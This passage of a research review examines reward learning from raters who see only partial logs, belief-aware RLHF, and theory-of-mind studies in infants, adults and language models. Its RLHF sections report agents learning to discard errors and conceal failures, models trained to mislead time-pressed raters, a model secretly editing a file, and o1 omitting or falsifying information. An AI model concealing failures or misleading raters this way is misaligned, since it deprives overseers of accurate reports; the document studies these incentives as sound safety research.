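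When the chance of success is below one-third, ordinary RLHF does not teach the agent to stop, which is the best behaviour, no matter how suspicious the rater is of silent logs. An agent that tries to install CUDA and discards its errors produces the same log as one that stops, unless the installation succeeds, in which case its log looks much better. So stopping looks worse to the rater than trying and discarding the errors.

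In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installer reports only errors, so if the log shows nothing about NumPy, the installation may have succeeded or the agent may never have attempted it. The agent can also choose a verbose setting that reports success, but the resulting log is long and the rater would rather not read it.

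In this example, installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failure subtracts 1, and the long log subtracts 1. The installation works half the time, so the best behaviour is to install NumPy with the default setting. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to skip NumPy, because it gets most of the credit without risking an error. If the rater thinks silence has only a 10% chance of meaning success, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to use the verbose setting to prove that it did the work. The agent therefore behaves worse when the rater is either too trusting or too sceptical.

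Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small agents with simulated raters. As they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the CUDA agent changed its behaviour exactly where predicted. The NumPy agent did too, except in four settings.

### What remains unknown when the rater's beliefs are known

A developer who includes the rater's beliefs in the calculation may still be unable to learn what the rater prefers, even with exact knowledge of the matrix B and unlimited comparisons, because several runs that the rater values differently can produce the same log. This differs from the earlier example with the boxes, where an observer who knew what the woman believed could learn her tastes from her choices.

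If two outcomes look the same to a rater, who gives the first a probability of 0.7 and the second a probability of 0.3, the ratings reveal only the weighted average of their values. If the true values are 10 and 0, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If they are 4 and 14, the average is also 7, since 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 7. The rater would give the same ratings in both cases, even though the first outcome is better in one case and the second is better in the other.

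Subtracting 6 from one value in the first pair and adding 14 to the other gives the second pair. These changes cancel in the rater's average, since 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 14 = 0. A set of changes that cancels like this for every log belongs to the kernel of B.

The return of a run is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. Different runs share some of their states, so changing the return of one run sometimes changes the return of others. This rules out some changes in the kernel, and the theorem concerns only those that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity and prove that the ratings determine the return up to a constant and any change in this set. If the set contains only zero, an observer who knows B can recover the return up to a constant.

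In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. Suppose the rater gives a probability of 0.1 to a silent success. The observer can work out the value of that success from other logs:

1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that tries to install NumPy without Python fails visibly and gets −1. A visible failure therefore costs 1.
2. An agent that installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy gets 0. Without the failure it would have got 1, so installing Python and stopping is worth 1.
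3. The rater values the silent log at 1.5. This is an average of 1, with weight 0.9, and the unknown value of a silent success, with weight 0.1. The unknown value must be 6.

The same approach fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether the agent left errors visible or discarded them, and no other log separates the two cases. Suppose the rater gives the first case a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Both are actually worth 10, but values of 9.4 and 11.4 would fit the ratings equally well. Under those values, discarding errors is the better policy if the installation works half the time, so a system that knew exactly what its rater believed could still learn to conceal its failures.

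### Four tests with a simulated rater

To test whether modelling the rater's beliefs helps in practice, Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on a simulated rater's choice probabilities, once in the ordinary way and once accounting for those beliefs. They then computed the best behaviour under each learned reward.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | With the rater's beliefs included | Best behaviour |
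|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it conceals a failure | Discard errors | Discard errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it conceals a failure | Show errors | Stop after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skip NumPy | Default setting | Default setting |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Verbose setting | Default setting | Default setting |

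Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four cases, and including the rater's beliefs corrected three of them. The correction failed in the first case because the ratings could not distinguish the two kinds of successful installation. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. So the method worked reliably only for NumPy, where the ratings contained enough information.

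The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so we can't infer from the remedy's success in three of the four how often it would work elsewhere. Each task had only a few possible runs, and the researchers gave the learning system the rater's exact beliefs. The paper also gives an example where some returns that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would. When more than one return fits, a developer would need either a further reason to choose one or a system that acts cautiously given the uncertainty.

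### How accurate the model of the rater must be

No developer will know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return:

error in the inferred return ≤ ρ × (size of the true return) × Q

Here ρ (rho) is the largest error allowed in the belief matrix. The factor Q does not depend on ρ, but it becomes very large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

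The NumPy example shows the effect of Q. Suppose a silent success is worth 6, and the rater gives it a probability of 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.12. The developer then infers a value of about 5.2. If the rater instead gives it a probability of 0.9 and the developer assumes 0.92, the inferred value is about 5.9. The developer's assumption is off by 0.02 in both cases, but the error in the inferred value is about eight times as large when the rater thinks a silent success is unlikely, because the rating then carries little information about its value.

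The matrix is a larger practical difficulty because it requires a probability for every possible run given every possible log, and these probabilities can differ between raters. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

Lang and Forré develop that idea with a model in which a rater cares about a limited number of features and judges an output by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they like or dislike it. In one example, the rater judges four pieces of computer code, and the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one piece has a vulnerability, and the rater overlooks it even though they can read all the code. Since the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the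 ratings contain no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and even a reward function that favours vulnerable code would fit the ratings.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice, removes the ambiguity. The rater still overlooks the first vulnerability, but a developer who knows this can compare the two ratings and work out how much a vulnerability matters to the rater.

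The developer has to know which vulnerability the rater missed. Suppose the rater values valid code at 1 and a vulnerability at −10, and so gives −9 to the code with the noticed vulnerability and 1 to the code with the missed one. If a system assumes the rater noticed both, no single value for a vulnerability will fit both ratings. The closest fit will be −5, half the true figure.

Lang and Forré also show that the developer's model need not match how the rater thinks. The model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model of the rater can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. These requirements conflict because a more flexible model can leave more possibilities open.

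They propose building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, hoping that a simple linear calculation can translate its internal representations into the features people care about. The idea draws on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to pick out recognisable concepts from a language model's internal activity. Their paper is theoretical, and they present the proposal as preliminary.

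### Why more comparisons may not help

Developers can usually collect more ratings more easily than they can find out what raters believed. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, calculate how much collecting more comparisons can compensate for mistaken beliefs, although the beliefs in their analysis are the learning system's rather than the raters'.

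The system in their model cannot see the true state of the world. It estimates the state from its observations and actions, using a learned and therefore imperfect account of how the world works. It then fits a reward function to people's comparisons, using these estimates in place of the true states. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the inferred reward is at most about

1/√N + ε/√ζ + √ζ

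where N is the number of comparisons and ε (epsilon) bounds the average error in the system's beliefs. ζ (zeta) is a small quantity added to keep the calculation stable. Raising it reduces the second term and increases the third, and Zolnouri and Cayci set it roughly in proportion to ε, which makes both terms about the size of √ε.

Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the first term but does not reduce the other two. To halve those, the system's beliefs have to become four times as accurate. Once N is well above 1/ε, further comparisons improve the guarantee very little. The guarantee is an upper bound, so a particular system might do better.

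The result depends on two assumptions that limit its use here. The first is that errors in the system's beliefs fade over time instead of building up. Zolnouri and Cayci's condition for this may be too strict when each state nearly determines the next, as it often does in a software installation. The second is that people's comparisons reflect the correct beliefs given what has been observed, plus random error. A rater who wrongly takes silence for success does not fit the model, and the bound does not measure how much damage such a rater would do. All the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

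### Experiments with raters short of time or information

Some researchers have tested larger systems by simulating a rater with limited information. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2024) in which the rater could tell that an agent had reached a goal, but not whether the goal was a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another experiment, by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model changed a file without the rater's knowledge, and the rater concluded that the model had completed a checklist.

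Real raters may have all the relevant material in front of them but too little time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct program. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at either task. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

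In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test, instead of for winning approval. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, nothing in the training encouraged good explanations, and many raters found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. Training on these raters' approval would have penalised a system for correct answers that it explained badly, much as the sceptical rater penalises an agent for installing NumPy silently.

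Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind the main result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs might account for much of it. The bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. When the three researchers corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

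They corrected only one experiment, and they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. In a longer post on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The mathematics and the robot hand still support that claim. But the figures from Wen and colleagues are not good evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead real raters.

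Language models sometimes leave things out, much as in the CUDA example. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 model, which sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out important information, according to the company's 2024 system card, or safety report, for the model. Suppose a model cannot finish a task because a file is missing, and does not mention this. A user who reads only the final message would not know about the file, just as the rater in the example does not know about the discarded error.

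Lang and colleagues do not establish why o1 did this, and raters with a partial view are only one possible explanation. Researchers could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on comparisons of the same runs, one judged by raters who see the full record of each run and the other by raters who see only the final message. If the second copy left out more of what mattered, the raters' limited view would be at least part of the reason.

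## How people use what others can see to judge what they want

Ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything that happened. Psychologists have tested whether people make the same assumption about each other, and some of the evidence comes from infants.

### Infants and an object the adult cannot see

In an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward devised in the 1990s, an infant watches someone repeatedly reach for object A and ignore object B. The objects then swap places, and the person reaches for one of them. Researchers time how long the infant looks, because infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Woodward's infants, aged 5 to 12 months, looked longer when the person took object B, which suggests that they expected the person to keep choosing A. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016), a review, reports that many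 laboratories have repeated this result.

If a person first reaches for object A when it is the only object present, and B appears later, infants look about equally long whichever one the person then takes. Reaching for the only object available does not show that the person prefers it to anything else.

Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2007) tested 12.5-month-olds with an object that the infants could see but a woman facing them could not. She sat behind two screens, with object A in front of a transparent one and object B in front of an opaque one, so she could see only A. She repeatedly reached around the transparent screen and took A. The experimenters then removed the screens and swapped the objects, and the woman reached for either A or B. The infants looked about equally long whichever object she reached for, as they do when A has been the only object present.

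In another condition, the woman put B in front of the opaque screen herself before she began reaching for A. She could not see B while she reached, but she knew it was there, and this time the infants looked longer when she later took B. They also looked longer in a third condition, where the screen was transparent and she could see B throughout. The infants seem to have inferred that she preferred A only when she knew she had a choice.

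The infants therefore behaved like the observer in the earlier screen example who knows that B is hidden and learns nothing from the choice of A. They also seem to have considered what the woman had seen earlier, since her view while reaching was the same whether or not she had placed B herself.

When B was hidden from the woman, infants looked equally long at both events, but infants who were merely confused would do the same. The other two conditions make confusion less likely. The condition in which the woman had placed B used the same screens, although the infants had also watched her handle it. In the condition with a transparent screen, they had not watched her handle B, and they still looked longer when she took it.

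Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, found the same pattern in infants half that age. In one experiment a large screen hid the second object from the adult, and in the other she sat with her back to it. The six-month-olds treated her reaching as a sign of preference only when she could see both objects. Baillargeon and colleagues describe a later study by Kim and Song that recorded where six-month-olds looked before the adult moved. The infants looked ahead to object A if she knew about object B, but not if she didn't.

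Ikeda, Kanakogi and Hirai (2022) wrote in *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants* that it was still unknown whether infants under 12 months can work out what another person sees.

### A preference or only a goal

Infants might also pass these tests without thinking about preferences. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, suggest that when an adult reaches for the only object present, infants may not see the reach as having a goal. Passing over a second object or making an effort to get around an obstacle would be a sign of a goal.

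To test this, they showed 9-month-olds an animated red block that repeatedly approached a single object. For 16 infants, the block went around a wall in its way. For another 16, it followed the same roundabout path with no wall. A second object then appeared. Infants who had seen the wall looked at the outcome for 10.8 seconds on average when the block went to the new object, and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. Infants who had seen no wall looked for 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, which was not a significant difference. So the infants in the wall group expected the block to keep approaching the old object, though they had no evidence of how the two objects compared.

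Baillargeon and colleagues interpret the same experiment differently. They think infants take the block's effort as a sign that it likes the object, and expect the liking to last. The looking times are compatible with both accounts.

On either account, the infants in the screen experiment must have used what the woman knew. They saw her pass over object B every time, so if they had relied only on their own view, they would have had the usual evidence of a goal or a preference. The accounts differ on what the infants concluded from her knowledge or ignorance.

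### Failed replications of infant false-belief experiments

There is more doubt about whether infants understand false beliefs. In a 2005 experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, 15-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy in a green box. While she was away, the toy moved to a yellow box. The infants looked longer if she then searched the yellow box, where the toy was, which suggests they expected her to act on her false belief. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explains that some researchers think infants can make such predictions using something simpler than a belief.

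Children may track only what someone has seen, which is simpler than working out what the person now believes. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, tried to separate the two by adding a condition in which the character was ignorant but had no false belief. The distinction matters less for the hidden object, because an infant can discount the woman's choice of A just by noticing that she has never seen B.

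The best-known failed replications are of a 2007 experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra. Two-year-olds watched a film in which a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes, then took it away while a woman's back was turned. Most of the 20 children in the analysis then looked towards the box where she should have expected to find the ball. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried to replicate this with 48 children and then with 78, and failed both times.

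Two of the original researchers later joined another attempt, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), which tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest with almost the same film. Of the 90 who gave usable data, only 49 looked to the correct side in a warm-up trial, in which the woman had seen where the ball was. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side when she had a false belief, about as many as would be expected by chance. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the film does not reliably lead children to predict what the woman will do, so it cannot measure whether they understand her beliefs. They say their results do not support any claim about whether infants have a theory of mind.

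A larger study comes closer to the screen experiments because it compared knowledge with ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis, Baillargeon and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from many laboratories. Where the 703 adults looked clearly depended on whether a character knew something or not. The looks of the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ as predicted, even though toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a character was going. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or failed to show it in this task.

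This result casts most doubt on Kim and Song's finding, which also relied on children's looks before an action. It is less direct evidence against the two studies that Luo worked on, which timed how long infants looked after the adult had reached. A toddler who does not look in anticipation might still notice afterwards that the action was unexpected. None of these replications repeated the screen experiments, so the claim that infants use what others can see to judge their preferences is plausible but less secure than the same claim about adults.

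### A student looking for lunch

Researchers can ask adults for numerical judgements and compare them with a model's. In the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues, a campus has two parking spots where any of three trucks might park, one selling Korean food, one Lebanese and one Mexican. A student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

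People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The truck they judge to be his favourite never appears in the scene, so an observer who considered only the trucks present could not work out this preference.

The model produces the same judgement using the three factors given earlier, for perception, belief update and planning. At the office door, the student can see the Korean truck but not the far spot. Once he rounds the building, he knows that the Lebanese truck is there and the Mexican one is not. Each step carries a small penalty in the model, so he would not walk around the building without a reason.

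A simplified calculation shows how the student's beliefs and tastes are linked. Suppose Mexican food is worth 10 to him and Korean food is worth 6. Walking to the far spot costs 1, and walking there and back costs 2. If he gives probability *p* to finding the Mexican truck, and would otherwise come back for Korean food, then setting off is worth

p × (10 − 1) + (1 − p) × (6 − 2) = 4 + 5p

This is more than 6, the value of stopping at the Korean truck, when *p* is above 0.4. If Mexican food were worth 20 to him, *p* would only have to be above about 0.13. An observer who sees him set off can conclude that he either thinks the Mexican truck is fairly likely to be there or likes Mexican food a lot. If the walk were twice as long and Mexican food were still worth 10, *p* would have to be above about 0.67, so the length of the walk is also evidence of what he believes.

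### Comparing the model with people's judgements

Baker and colleagues made 78 short animations, varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the student's path. They analysed 73, leaving out five in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational person. Seventeen volunteers from a university pool took part, and the researchers excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other 16 rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot when he set out.

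The researchers then compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. One assumes that the student's beliefs are true, so he always knows where the trucks are. Another assumes that walking takes him no effort. The third, a motion heuristic, predicts the ratings from whether he moves towards or away from each truck, without modelling his mind.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The researchers fitted the models to some of the scenarios and tested them on the rest. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

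| Model | What the student likes | What the student believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs assumed true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes true beliefs was bound to do badly on the belief question, since it cannot represent a student who is wrong about the far spot. Its result for desires is more informative, because people can say which food the student likes without mentioning his beliefs. Assuming true beliefs still lowered the correlation with people's desire ratings from 0.91 to 0.72, which means the share of variation explained fell from about 83% to about 52%. So people seem to take account of what the student could see and believed when they judge his tastes.

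A correlation of 0.72 is still fairly high for a model that ignores false beliefs. This is probably because the student often ends up at the truck he likes best, for example when he rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck and stays there. Ignoring false beliefs matters most when he goes looking for a truck that isn't there.

The motion heuristic predicted people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78), but only after the researchers fitted five weights to people's belief ratings. Most of its belief predictions also fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. Even so, the evidence that people reason about the student's mind comes from the desire ratings, where the heuristic did worst of all. The belief ratings alone would not show it.

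The desire ratings provide less evidence than 73 scenarios might suggest. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. The full model correctly predicted how desire ratings differed between types, but once the researchers took type into account, its predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relation to those ratings. Belief ratings varied more within each type, and the model predicted some of that variation.

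The animations showed the area the student could see at each step, so participants did not have to work out his line of sight. The experiment therefore tested how people use information about what someone can see, more than how well they can work out that information themselves.

### Working out what someone saw

The second experiment reversed the task by telling participants what the student liked and asking them to work out what he had seen. Three food carts stood at the north, west and east ends of a building, and participants could not see which was where. They knew that the student preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would keep searching until he found the best open cart.

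In one scenario, the student could see the north cart from the start. He walked far enough to see the west cart, then went back to the north cart and ate there. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart was in the west but closed, and the Colombian cart was in the east. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have continued east to look for Afghani food.

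The researchers analysed answers from 176 people about 19 paths. The full model's correlation with these answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumed true beliefs. The motion heuristic reached only 0.61, even after the researchers refitted it for this task with 48 weights. Someone may move towards a cart only to look, so their movement is a poor guide to what is there.

### A closed noodle shop

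Evans and colleagues asked people to explain behaviour in their own words, which shows whether people think of ignorance as an explanation without being prompted. The researchers used the earlier example of a diner who takes a long route that avoids a donut shop and ends at a vegetarian café.

In the first experiment, participants knew that the diner was well informed, and they had already seen him go to the café twice. They rated several explanations for the long route and found it most plausible that he was avoiding the temptation of the donut shop.

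In the second experiment, the noodle shop on the route was closed, and participants knew nothing about the diner's tastes or knowledge. Forty people wrote explanations for the route. One wrote that the diner was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and "ended up settling for vegetarian cafe". Explanations based on a false belief or a simple preference were more common than those based on temptation. The experiments differed in several ways, so people's explanations may have changed for reasons other than the change in what the diner might have known.

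Another 31 people explained a route on which the diner passed one donut shop and ate at another further on. Some suggested that he did not know the closer one was open. For both routes, the model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the participants'.

A third experiment tested whether people infer preferences just by counting choices. Fifty participants saw the diner choose the donut shop twice and the café once, and 54% judged that he preferred the café. The model's probability for this preference was 59%. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result does not show that most people would make this judgment, but many participants clearly did not go by the more frequent choice.

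### Whether people's judgements are correct

These experiments measure how people judge others, not whether those judgements are right. The student and the diner are figures on a screen whose paths the researchers chose, so they have no real tastes to check the judgements against. A model with a correlation of 0.91 predicts observers' judgements well. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for evaluating such models by standards other than human judgement.

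One such standard would be the later choices of real people. Researchers could film diners who don't know which stalls are open, ask observers to guess each diner's favourite, and then let the diners choose with every stall open and in view.

Baker and colleagues suspect that observers would judge what people want accurately in some settings and badly in others. People may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, so an observer who expects efficient planning will often be right. But observers may also expect it in situations where people do not plan well. A program designed to reproduce observers' judgements would then reproduce their mistakes too.

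## False-belief tests of language models

Researchers have given language models many of the stories that psychologists use with children, usually as text followed by a question about what a character believes or will do. Language models learn from a great deal of writing in which people explain one another's actions, and may learn from it how to work out what someone believes, but they may also have learned the test stories themselves.

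### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind may have emerged in large language models without anyone training them for it. Keller and Eisenmann explain that, for the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of these tasks. Six-year-old children do about as well.

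Tomer Ullman responded to the first report by making small changes to the stories, such as making the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original versions but often failed the altered ones. It predicted that the character would believe the bag held chocolate even though she could see the popcorn, which suggests that it was responding to the story's familiar outline rather than to what she could see.

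Pi and colleagues (2025) found another explanation for many of these errors. When they spelled out what Ullman's changes implied, for example that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, models got many of the answers right. The models may therefore have been able to infer what a character believes from what the character sees, but missed that the character could see into the bag. A mistake at either step affects inferences about preferences in the same way, because both mistakes attribute the wrong belief to the character.

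### Who perceived what, and what they believe

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested these two steps separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, using two existing sets of stories. In ToMi, someone leaves a room, and someone else may move an object while they are away. In FANToM, people leave a conversation, miss what the others say, and later rejoin it.

For the first step, eight models had to list everyone who perceived each sentence of a story or each remark in a conversation. Their average accuracy was 78.1% on ToMi and 92.6% on FANToM. Most did about equally well whether or not the character ended up with a false belief.

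For the second step, the researchers gave the models the whole story with a correct list of who had perceived each sentence, and asked the usual question about the character. In a further test, they deleted every sentence the character had not perceived. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of ToMi false-belief questions that each answered correctly.

| Model | Whole story | Whole story and a correct list of who perceived what | Only what the character perceived |
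|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60% | 61% | 97% |

The list showed that the character had missed the move, but only Claude 3 Sonnet clearly benefited from it. When the text no longer mentioned the move, all five models were nearly perfect. Their main difficulty was ignoring information the character lacked, so their errors look egocentric, much like those of the three-year-olds who have seen the pencils in the Smarties tube.

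Given the whole story, Llama 3 70B answered only 45% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, and GPT-4o answered 64%. The correct list raised Llama's score on true beliefs to 81% but lowered its score on false ones to 32%. The list seems to have made Llama more likely to answer with the object's real location in every story, without helping it distinguish true-belief stories from false-belief ones.

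An observer of real people needs to get both kinds right. If the observer wrongly assumed that the woman with the two boxes had missed the swap, they would infer the opposite of her real preference.

### Deleting what the character missed

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already turned this idea into a method called SimToM. A model first lists the events in the story that a character knows about. In a separate prompt, it then answers the question using only those events. On ToMi's false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-4's score from 25.5% to 87.75%, compared with 74.25% when GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step about the whole story.

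Filtering the story in a separate step before answering raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 67.25% to 81%. When Wilf and colleagues had it filter and answer in a single prompt, it scored only 58.75%, worse than with no filtering. It tended to give the object's real location, presumably because the prompt still contained the full story. When people filtered the story instead, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 96%, so most of its errors in the two-step version came from poor filtering.

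In Jung and colleagues' method, the model lists who perceived each sentence of a story, and a simple program, rather than the model, deletes the sentences that the character in question did not perceive. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo answered every false-belief question in ToMi correctly. Llama 3 70B answered 74% correctly with its own lists and 98% with correct ones, so mistakes about who perceived what caused it to miss about a quarter of the questions.

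FANToM is harder because a model gets credit only if it correctly answers five kinds of question about the same piece of information. GPT-4o rose from 1.7% to 56.6% on FANToM's false-belief questions, and correct lists of who heard what added only another half a percentage point. The remaining failures must therefore have a cause other than confusion about who heard what.

Scores without any filtering depend heavily on the details of the test. GPT-4 scored 25.5% in one study and GPT-4 Turbo scored 78% in the other, on versions of the same stories. The studies also used different answer formats.

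After the deletion, the story contains only what the character knows, so a model can treat the character's beliefs as true. The same method could work for preferences. An observer who knew that the shopper had looked only at the first page of results could delete the second page from the record and apply the ordinary revealed-preference argument to the rest. The observer wouldn't need a model of belief, but would still have to find out what to delete.

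In ToMi that is easy, because the narrator reports every event and says who was in the room. Wilf and colleagues also tried 30 questions about real-life situations, including one from a blog post by someone whose romantic interest had not replied to a message. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly guessed from a passing mention of studying that the other person was busy with schoolwork, but in other cases it invented facts.

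### Whether word statistics explain the scores

Some researchers suspect that models pass these tests by picking up patterns in how words occur together. For example, a model might favour whichever container the story mentions first or most often. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

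The researchers used 192 short passages based on 12 stories about a moved object. Every passage mentions each location exactly twice. The researchers varied which location came first, which came last, and whether the character was present for the move. Each passage stops just before naming the object's location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings.

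In 14 of the 41 models, the original location became more likely when the character had missed the move. The researchers balanced the order and number of mentions, so these can't explain the result. The models scored 56.4% on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best, OLMo 2 13B, scored 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one passage scored 82.7%. Scores generally rose with model size, by about 8 percentage points for a tenfold increase in parameters.

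Trott and colleagues also asked whether patterns in text could account for how people answer. For every model, knowing whether the character had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after the researchers controlled for the model's own probabilities. So these models had not captured everything that people use to answer.

Both people and a typical model favoured the original location more when the passage ended with what John "thinks" than when it ended with where John "looks", and the effect was about equally strong in both. People often say that someone "thinks" something when it is doubtful or false, and a model could learn this from text without keeping track of what John saw.

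Word statistics therefore explain some of the answers. The 14 models were responding to something beyond counts and word order, but tests of behaviour alone can't rule out that it was a subtler pattern in the text. Trott and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5, which may do better. None of the larger open models they ran separately beat OLMo 2 13B, and the best, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 73.4%.

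### What another person can see

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted 46 tasks, most of them from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions and tested 22 models on them in Chinese and English. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall.

Five hundred of the questions are about what another person perceives from a different position. Some are like the card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other, while the rest are about how a set of objects looks from another seat. Median accuracy on these questions was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Egocentric errors would produce a score this low, since a model that describes its own view is wrong whenever the views differ.

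People find these questions easy. Pairs of trained annotators agreed on 93.6% of the answers according to the paper's table, and on all of them according to its text. But the researchers made 300 of the 500 questions from only five example scenes by swapping the names of the objects. A model that misreads those few layouts will fail hundreds of questions, so the 20% figure rests on less evidence than it seems to.

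In another task, See-Know, the model has to say what characters know and do given what they have perceived. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task and 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children learn to answer later. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and might have done better if it had been allowed to reason first. Newer models may also have improved, so the result is a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

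### Beliefs that change

An observer who wants to learn from someone's past choice needs to know what that person believed at the time, which may differ from what they believe now. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested language models on this with 5,794 questions about conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one conversation, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Partway through, Alex learns that it requires 24 hours' notice.

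Six models averaged 63.9% when asked what a character believed after such a change, but 27.7% when asked what the character had believed before it. Guessing would give 25%. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.3% and 40.9% respectively. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs, probably because it often gave the new belief instead.

Suppose an observer is trying to work out how much the dinner matters to Alex, who did not book the day before. Not booking looks like indifference if the observer assumes that Alex knew the rule all along, but if Alex thought there was no hurry, it is almost no evidence of how much Alex cares.

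Nguyen and colleagues wrote the conversations with a language model, verified them with automatic checks, and did not test people on the same questions, so some of the models' errors may be due to faulty questions. All six models were fairly small or old by the standards of 2026.

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, November 2026) studies when a new perception should change a belief. In one of its 2,415 items, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her good reason to change her mind, but just noticing a carton of almond milk nearby does not. The items cover the five familiar senses and the sense of one's own body position, though the models only read descriptions.

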